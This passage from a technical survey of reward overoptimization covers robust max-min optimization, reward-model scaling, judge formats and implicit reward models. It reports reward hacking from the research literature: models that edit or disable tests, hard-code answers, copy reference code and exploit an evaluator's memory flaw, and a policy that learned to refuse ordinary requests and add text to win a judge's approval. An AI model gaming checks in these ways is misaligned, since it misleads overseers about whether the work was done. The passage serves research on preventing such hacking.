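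Let $L$ be the ratio of the new policy's visit frequencies to the old ones, and let $\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[(L-1)^2]$ be the chi-squared divergence between them. Part of the shift $L-1$ lines up with $P$, and since $Z$ is uncorrelated with $P$, that part can't hurt. The rest has size $\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2}$, so

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal R_r}\mathbb E_\pi[R]=r\,\mathbb E_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2}.$$

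Suppose $r=0.4$ and the policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The divergence $\chi^2$ must then be at least 1. If it is exactly 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.4. If it is 2, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.52. The true reward is guaranteed not to fall only if the divergence is at most about 1.19. The objective therefore penalizes changes in behaviour that don't help the proxy.

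The main comparison is with Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. ORPO penalizes the whole shift, including the part that raises the proxy reward, and weighs the penalty differently.

Neither the correlation nor the variance constrains $R$ on behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The worst candidate can be arbitrarily bad there, so the guarantee covers only policies that stick to behaviour the reference policy showed. In continuous tasks, both methods must estimate $L$ with a neural network, and the original ORPO code trained that network too little. In Traffic, the network estimated that the reference policy never showed about 0.04% of the ORPO policy's behaviour. The paper therefore also tests ORPO with an estimator trained for longer.

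### Restricting the candidates to known features

Most functions in $\mathcal R_r$ are implausible as human goals. The linear version of the method keeps only candidates of the form $R=\theta^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of features known to the developer and $\theta$ contains unknown, non-negative weights. It therefore assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, that the developer knows whether more or less of each feature is better, and that $r$ is correct. When the list is short, very few candidates remain. With three features, the mean, variance and correlation conditions give three equations in three unknowns, which have at most two solutions unless some of the equations are redundant.

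The paper uses five tasks. In Traffic, the proxy again replaces commute time with velocity. In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost. In Glucose, the proxy measures the expected cost to the patient, while the true reward measures health risk. In Tomato, an agent that should water plants gets a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The fifth task is RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

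The linear version ran only in Traffic and Pandemic. The Glucose and RLHF rewards each have a single feature, which makes a linear version trivial, and the Tomato reward doesn't break down cleanly into features. The results below are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, with zero set at that policy's average.

| Task and measure | ORPO | ORPO, longer-trained estimator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
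|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: true reward | 16.91 | 10.26 | 12.70 | 16.46 |
| Traffic: worst of all candidates | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Traffic: worst linear, proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.44 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: worst linear, true features | −0.83 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic: true reward | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 3.65 |
| Pandemic: worst of all candidates | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
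| Pandemic: worst linear, proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.36 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic: worst linear, true features | −2.65 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

The linear version earns more true reward than the unrestricted one in both tasks. Its worst case is also better when the candidates are linear in the proxy's features, the setting it was trained for, but far worse when all candidates are included. When the candidates are linear in the true reward's features, some of which were missing in training, its worst case is slightly worse in Traffic but still better in Pandemic.

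The method's theorem guarantees that the trained policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least the worst-case value, provided that the true reward is among the candidates. For the unrestricted version, that value is negative in all five tasks, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. For the linear version, it is positive in both tasks, at 0.20 and 0.65. But this guarantee assumes that the true reward uses only the proxy's features, which doesn't hold in either task, and with the right features both values are negative. The policies did improve on the reference policy, by a wide margin in Traffic, but the guarantee doesn't explain that improvement.

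ORPO earned more true reward than unrestricted max-min in Traffic, Tomato (6.28 against 4.56) and RLHF (8.30 against 5.38), but less in Pandemic and slightly less in Glucose. Pandemic was the only clear case of hacking, where ORPO raised the proxy reward by 1.75 but left the true reward below its starting point. Training the estimator for longer fixed this and brought ORPO's true reward to 1.18, close to max-min's 1.25. Linear max-min raised the proxy reward much further, to 7.60, and still earned the most true reward. At least in this task, limiting the proxy reward wasn't what protected the true reward.

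The results also depend heavily on $r$, which a developer doesn't know. The paper tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 for unrestricted max-min. Only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true reward than the reference policy in Traffic, and only values of 0.7 and above did in Pandemic. The paper picks the $r$ with the best worst-case return, a method that doesn't require the true reward and avoided the bad settings here. However, the paper has no principled rule for choosing $r$, and suggests estimating it from a sample of true reward labels where those are available.

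Whether or not the guarantee holds, the linear form lets a developer see which feature a policy is most exposed on, because the worst candidate is a short list of weights. For the ORPO policy in Pandemic, the worst candidate built from the true features puts a weight of 0.95 on political cost, the term that the proxy left out. However, a feature can receive a weight only if the developer includes it. *Robust Optimization* acknowledges that choosing features is an unsolved problem, and that in Glucose it is hard to know which of the many health indices to include without medical expertise.

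### A score computed by a program

Many current language models train on rewards that a fixed program computes, for instance by running code against tests. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used such a reward to train a model to write GPU kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic inside neural networks. Each task supplies a reference implementation in PyTorch, a standard library, and the model has to write a faster replacement. The score is

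$$S=\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}\left(0.3+\frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right),$$

where the $T$s are running times and correctness means matching the reference on random inputs.

In early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy often reused the reference implementation instead of writing a working kernel, either by copying it outright or by keeping it as a fallback behind a broken kernel. The formula rewards this because a copy is correct and as fast as the baseline, so it scores 1.3. A newly written kernel that works but takes twice as long scores 0.8, and one with a small bug scores 0.

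The training algorithm made matters worse. It compares each response with others to the same task by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If one response out of 16 scores above 0 and the rest score 0, that response ends up 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, whether it scored 1.3 or 0.01. When a weak model can't write a single correct kernel, a copy may well be the only response that scores above 0, so making the reward smaller wouldn't have helped.

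Baronio and colleagues moved to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and found a subtler exploit. On tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel, the model rewrote the easy operations and left the expensive one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The researchers then added checks that give zero reward to any response containing PyTorch's ready-made operators, exception handling, or the empty class bodies that had let a response inherit the reference. Because these checks examine only the text of the code, they would also reject legitimate exception handling, though a good kernel seldom needs it.

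The evaluation program also had a flaw. It ran the reference implementation first, so the tested kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass. Running the tested kernel first fixed this.

With these fixes, training raised the share of held-out tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and the average speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times the baseline. Both results use the best of 16 attempts of eight turns each. The reward weights also needed some tuning. When Baronio and colleagues gave partial credit for code that compiled, the model produced kernels that compiled and did little else. When they gave correctness a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, the model produced correct kernels but explored less for speed.

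In Pan and colleagues' simulated tasks, the stronger agents hacked more, whereas in the kernel experiments the weaker model hacked more often and more crudely. These results are consistent if hacking depends on how hard the exploit is compared with the honest solution. Copying the reference takes almost no skill, so a model that can't do the task can still earn reward by copying. Disrupting a merge to raise average speed probably takes more skill than a weak driving policy has.

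### When the policy can edit the test

Baronio and colleagues describe the exploits but don't report how often they occurred, and their true reward is whatever the repaired program measures. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the exploit rate and the true reward can both be measured exactly. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. It receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and it returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as hacking if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

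The test correctly checks the arithmetic and the use of the numbers, so a policy that passes it without tampering has solved the problem. But the proxy doesn't require the policy to leave the test and the problem unchanged.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly on the proxy, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Only two learned to hack the proxy. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

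Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training after a common preliminary step, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate of nearly zero. During reinforcement learning, two models that had been honest before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and the paper reports over 96% at the final evaluation. Their true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, which is overoptimization in the strict sense. Llama3.1-8B went through the same procedure, and its hacking rate stayed near zero.

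The type of exploit also depended on the model's training history. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's hacks, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone and did so about 60% of the time. It left the test intact and changed the target to a number it could reach.

Several remedies worked without changing the test, which left the reward as exploitable as before. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked during reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. As with the agents of differing capability in the 2022 experiments, the harm from a fixed reward ranged from none visible to near-total depending on the policy, so an exploit rate measured with one policy can't be treated as a property of the reward.

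Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response hacked kept the hacking rate below 20% while true reward continued to improve. This held for penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the larger ones worked better. Every hack in this task requires tampering with a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect one. A strict instruction not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but it drove true reward to zero.

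Khalifa and colleagues recommend a more direct repair, which is to keep the tests where the policy can't write to them. That would have blocked the disabled tests, and checking the answer against the original numbers and target would have blocked the altered problems. Protecting the test file wouldn't have been enough on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems on which they tested the trained models without further training. There, an AI monitor judged that 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits, up from 3% before any of this training. The monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact rates are uncertain. The exploits typically left the test file unchanged and hard-coded the answers needed to pass, so catching them requires tests that the model hasn't seen.

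## Reward model size and the overoptimization curve

A weighted sum of a few named features is about as small as a reward class gets, and policies still exploited it. With learned reward models, the easiest way to shrink the class is to train a smaller network. That might remove spurious peaks, or it might exclude the true reward, as with the straight lines and quadratics earlier. Researchers have varied reward model size in several experiments since 2022, and in most of them the larger model resisted overoptimization better.

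### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion. They trained every proxy on the same 90,000 comparisons. They also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward. They shifted the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled it to a standard deviation of 1.

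One of the questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes and flying debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, and it was also the best of 1,000. The best of 30,000 was a wrong answer about potholes. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge", so gold rewards can also be wrong for riddles.

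Single questions jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold reward is approximately

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out shapes, without a theory that predicts them. They did put the best-of-n formula to a real test: they chose it from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

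For best-of-n, they took the KL divergence from the standard formula, which has a short derivation. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a given response beats a random one. For a random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes a response at that rank. Averaging the logarithm gives

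$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result does not depend on the reward model, so a small proxy and a large one have the same KL divergence at the same $n$.

However, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound. The derivation treats ranks as continuous, which fails when a single response has substantial probability. If a model has two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 1,000 and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, that is about 0.002. A specific answer of several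 sentences usually has a probability below one in a billion, but a short answer such as "A sponge" probably doesn't.

### Where the curves peak

The derivative of the best-of-n formula is $\alpha-2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

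$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Suppose that $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.15$ for best-of-n (both values are invented). Gold reward then peaks at 0.60 when $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples. It falls to 0.57 at n = 1,000 and 0.40 at n = 60,000. The table shows how the peak moves when $\beta$ changes.

| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at peak | Peak gold reward | KL at which the gain is gone |
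|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.150 | 4 | 0.60 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.075 | 16 | 1.20 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.25 | 16 | 1.01 | 122 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

Halving $\beta$ in best-of-n doubles the peak and moves it to about 24 million samples, so a developer with that reward model would never see the decline. In reinforcement learning, the formula for the peak has $\beta$ in an exponent, and cutting $\beta$ by a fifth raises the peak by almost half.

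### What a larger proxy changes

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy. Only $\beta$ depended on size, and it fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In best-of-n, both constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and $\beta$ again fell. Larger proxies therefore reached a higher peak, and did so later.

If $\alpha$ is the same for all sizes, all the reinforcement learning curves cross at $d=1$, where the logarithm is zero. Below $d=1$, the formula predicts more gold reward for the smaller proxy, but this is close to the region where the formula probably fails. Above it, the larger proxy gives more gold reward at every KL divergence.

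Gao and colleagues use $\alpha$ to measure how much noise in the proxy slows the rise in gold reward relative to proxy reward from the start. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to responses unlike the training data, on which the proxy fails, so they interpret the fall in $\beta$ as a gain in robustness. This is plausible, but fitting two constants to one curve can't show that two separate mechanisms produced it.

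There was little sign that small reward models need less data than large ones, which is the usual argument for using them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and the large ones did not need noticeably more comparisons to get past that point, though the paper warns that other results inside OpenAI were inconsistent with this threshold. Beyond it, the larger proxies generally improved faster. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

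Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with open models. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a separately built 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences supplied the gold reward. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree. Larger proxies again led to higher final gold reward, but combining several proxies in an ensemble still helped even at the largest size, which was about as big as the policy.

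Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, and the larger policy did not appear to find the proxy's errors sooner. It started out better and gained less, but the two policies had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This differs from the simulated traffic and pandemic tasks, where more capable agents typically did more damage. Because the comparison covered only two sizes, it is weak evidence that policy size doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

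Retraining the reward model during optimization can partly make up for a high $\beta$. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new proxy for each, and if the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward increases by $\beta d\log k$. The increase is proportional to $\beta$, so under these assumptions the weakest reward models gain most from retraining. The formula must fail at some number of rounds, because the reward it predicts grows without limit as $k$ increases.

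Every proxy had the same functional form, so the experiments can't show whether a different form would have had a lower $\beta$ at the same size.

Gao and colleagues conjectured that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, and found weak support for this in gold rewards at n = 1,000 across many combinations of model size and data. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied a related question with model size fixed. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They then measured how much gold reward a policy gained from optimizing a proxy, relative to what it gained from optimizing the gold model directly.

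The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies of the same size and form still produced quite different policies when their accuracy was similar. These results suggest that the conjecture is at best a rough guide, but they don't directly refute it, because accuracy is a coarser measure than loss and Wen and colleagues measured it on a public benchmark rather than on held-out training data.

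### How much reward a dataset can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives one, in which the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

The theory starts from a large pool of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool admissible as answers. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. Then the average gain $\Delta$ of any policy that uses the comparisons satisfies

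$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ holds because the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed under the starting policy, and raising its mean by $\Delta$ takes a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. The limit from $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so no policy can do better on average than picking the best of those $2pM$. The largest of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

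With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, for example, the ceiling is $3.58\sigma$ and the matching KL budget is 6.4, or about 1,600 samples in best-of-n. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one adds no guaranteed gain. Doubling the dataset raises the ceiling by 5%, to $3.77\sigma$. The paper also constructs a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling when $M$ and $K$ are large.

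This upper bound holds however the developer fits the proxy to the comparisons, whether with a tiny network, a huge one, a linear head or anything else. But it assumes that rewards are independent across responses, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about any answer outside the comparisons, however similar. No inductive bias can predict those rewards better than another, because they have no structure to exploit. The bound therefore does not rule out a safer functional form when rewards are related across responses.

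Suppose instead that reward depends only on length, that standardized lengths are normally distributed, and that the developer doesn't know whether longer or shorter is better. A single noiseless comparison shows which is better. A policy with a KL budget of 10 can then gain $\sigma\sqrt{20}$, or $4.5\sigma$, whereas the bound for one comparison is at most $1.5\sigma$, even with $p=1$. A reward class that matches the structure of the true reward can therefore exceed the limit from $M$ by a wide margin, but the limit from $K$ still applies.

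In this theory, the ideal proxy never overoptimizes. It gives each response its average gold reward given the data, so a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, and raising one raises the other. The formula therefore describes an upper limit that levels off, and doesn't predict how far a real proxy falls below it.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the gold labels and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a linear head as proxies. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested using best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The result was similar for the larger proxies (98.9% and 97.2%) and for an idealized version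 of reinforcement learning that reweights the same samples.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. In either version, returns to data diminish very quickly.

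The good fit doesn't confirm the theory's assumption that rewards are independent. The test prompts and their responses were new, so if rewards were independent, the comparisons would have been useless and the gain would have been zero. All the measured gain therefore came from generalization, which the theory leaves out. The paper treats $p$ as a stand-in for how well preferences carry over between prompts. A functional form could well change the amount of generalization.

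### Judges that answer and judges that reason

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size and format of reward models that pick the better of two stories. Answer-only judges give the verdict immediately, while thinking judges write out their reasoning first. The researchers trained both kinds, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of the held-out votes.

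Raychev and colleagues trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with online DPO. In this method, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge then compared stories from different runs and stages of training. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

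Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs at every size. But answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, by 126 points on average across all eight. These were the six best settings:

| Judge | Policy size | Peak gold Elo | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B answer-only | 8B | 1736 | 450 |
| 14B answer-only | 4B | 1719 | 430 |
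| 8B answer-only | 4B | 1549 | 460 |
| 8B thinking | 4B | 1507 | 460 |
| 4B answer-only | 4B | 1488 | 420 |
| 14B thinking | 4B | 1451 | 440 |

Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Across the grid, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points, or roughly a 69% chance of beating the earlier policy. The gain for thinking judges was 116 points, although the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. These averages use each run's five best snapshots, with one run per setting.

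Most of the best runs peaked close to step 460, where the recording stopped, so they may not have started to decline yet. The clearest declines occurred with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end, but the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. In a separate set of ratings, the 4-billion-parameter policy's score from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 after the peak, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The larger policy's early peak doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 result, which compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal numbers of steps.

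Training the judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. A thinking judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step judge was better.

Another 2026 experiment suggests the opposite about format. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Training policies against non-reasoning judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to severe reward hacking in every case. Larger judges generally delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak gold score, much as in 2022. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising until the end of training.

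A judge's agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses did not predict whether it would be hacked. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and the reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. When Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without showing it the gold judge's reasoning, its agreement hardly changed, at 85.1, but the hacking returned.

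The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether reasoning helps, but in both, the judges that did best worked like the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only gold judge, and answer-only judges did best. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning gold judge, and the judges that did best had copied its reasoning. Perhaps a proxy that resembles the gold judge makes the same mistakes, so exploiting the proxy also raises the gold score.

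The policies' outputs fit this explanation. The highest-scoring policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded the gold judge to approve. In one of the best answer-only settings in the creative writing experiment, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A different judge, also from the Qwen3 family, preferred the answer-only policies' stories in just 42 of 80 comparisons. So these gold ratings are a doubtful measure of quality. The ranking of formats is even more doubtful, partly because judge training differed between formats in both experiments.

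### Small networks and simple exploits

The same worry applies to the scalar reward models, though less strongly. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model was also a GPT-3 network with a scalar head. A 3-billion-parameter proxy resembles it more than a 3-million-parameter one, and may look robust partly for that reason. The replication with a separately built gold model makes this resemblance less likely to be the whole explanation.

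Larger networks also start from better pretrained models. A network with 3 billion random weights would probably learn little from 90,000 comparisons, so the large proxies presumably owe their advantage to pretraining rather than capacity itself. Across model families, where pretraining and preference data differ, size is a much weaker predictor of performance. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit reward models. Average accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, and the model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion on most kinds of exploit.

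Still, within a model family, shrinking the reward model has made overoptimization worse in almost every comparison. This is likely because a small network can easily learn simple rules, such as "apologies are good" or "longer is better", but has trouble with intricate ones, such as when an apology is appropriate. It may even rely on length more than a large network does. Policies exploit simple rules like these, so limiting the network's complexity can prevent it from learning the true reward while still letting it learn the rules that policies exploit.

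The experiments on size don't count against a restriction that directly rules out the exploits, for instance by preventing the score from depending on length. Testing such a restriction requires keeping the backbone and the preference data the same and changing only how the network's internal vectors or token probabilities become a score.

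## Scoring with a linear head or with token probabilities

Explicit and implicit reward models allow almost exactly this test, because developers can train both from the same language model with the same preference pairs and loss. Explicit models usually rank unfamiliar responses better, with notable exceptions in mathematics and code, but it is much less clear that explicit models are harder to exploit.

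### The two formulas

An explicit reward model uses the standard formula, $r_{\text{EX}}(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the hidden vector after the whole response. An implicit reward model compares the trained language model $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before training:

$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\big.\big.\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=\beta\sum_k\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

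Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also writes out the sum over tokens, which appears because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose training makes the first token of a three-token response twice as likely, leaves the second unchanged and makes the third a quarter as likely. The response is then half as likely as before, and with $\beta=0.1$ its score is −0.07.

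The formula comes from the KL-penalized objective, whose optimal policy gives each response its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses to a prompt have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can therefore use the log-ratio directly in the loss and train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting model is both a policy and a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as direct preference optimization (DPO).

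In principle, the implicit formula can represent almost any reward function $r$. A language model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ has an implicit reward equal to $r$ up to a constant for each prompt, which preference pairs can't determine. But a real network can't represent every such distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that if the policy network can't express the true reward, DPO can reverse the order of preferences and becomes very sensitive to which pairs the data contain. Explicit reward models have limits too, though, and a network with billions of parameters can fit most preference datasets with either formula. Any difference between them is therefore more likely to come from inductive bias than from what they can represent.

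### What one training step does to other responses

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked out how training on one preference pair changes the score of another response. Their analysis keeps the backbone fixed and trains only the last layer.

For an explicit reward model, the last layer is the weight vector $w$. Let $g$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta g\,[\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)]$ to $w$, so the score of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

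$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(x',y')=\eta g\;\phi(x',y')^\top\big[\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\big].$$

The score rises if the new response's hidden vector aligns more closely with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's. The wording affects the score only through that vector. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so raising a chosen response's score should also raise the scores of its paraphrases.

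For an implicit reward model, the last layer is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden vector gives a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. To first order in $\eta$, the change in score is now

$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(x',y')=\eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_c)\,\phi(x',y'_{<k})^\top\phi(x,y_{c,<l})-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_r)\,\phi(x',y'_{<k})^\top\phi(x,y_{r,<l})\Big].$$

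Every position in the new response interacts with every position in the two training responses. The coefficient $\rho_{kl}$ depends on the actual tokens. Write $p$ for the next-token distribution at position $l$ of the training response $v$, and $q$ for the one at position $k$ of the new response. Then

$$\rho_{kl}(v)=\mathbf 1[y'_k=v_l]-p(y'_k)-q(v_l)+\sum_t p(t)\,q(t).$$

If the two tokens match, the coefficient is positive and the term behaves much as in the explicit model. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, and it is most negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place. This happens with interchangeable words such as "yes" and "sure", because a higher probability for one leaves less for the other.

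Suppose the chosen answer to a prompt is "yes" and the rejected one is "no", each a single token. Here the hidden vector depends only on the prompt, so the coefficients alone determine how each answer's score changes. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Answer | Probability | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.44 | 0.80 |
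| no | 0.3 | −0.44 | 0.76 | −1.20 |
| sure | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

Training on "yes" lowers the scores of "sure" and "never" by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about which of those two is better.

In longer responses, the hidden vectors differ between positions and give the coefficients different weights. The contexts in a paraphrase of the chosen response are more like those in the chosen response than those in the rejected one, so the paraphrase's negative coefficients with the chosen response have more weight. The paraphrase's score can then fall, while the score of a paraphrase of the rejected response can rise.

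### A case where the implicit model cannot generalize

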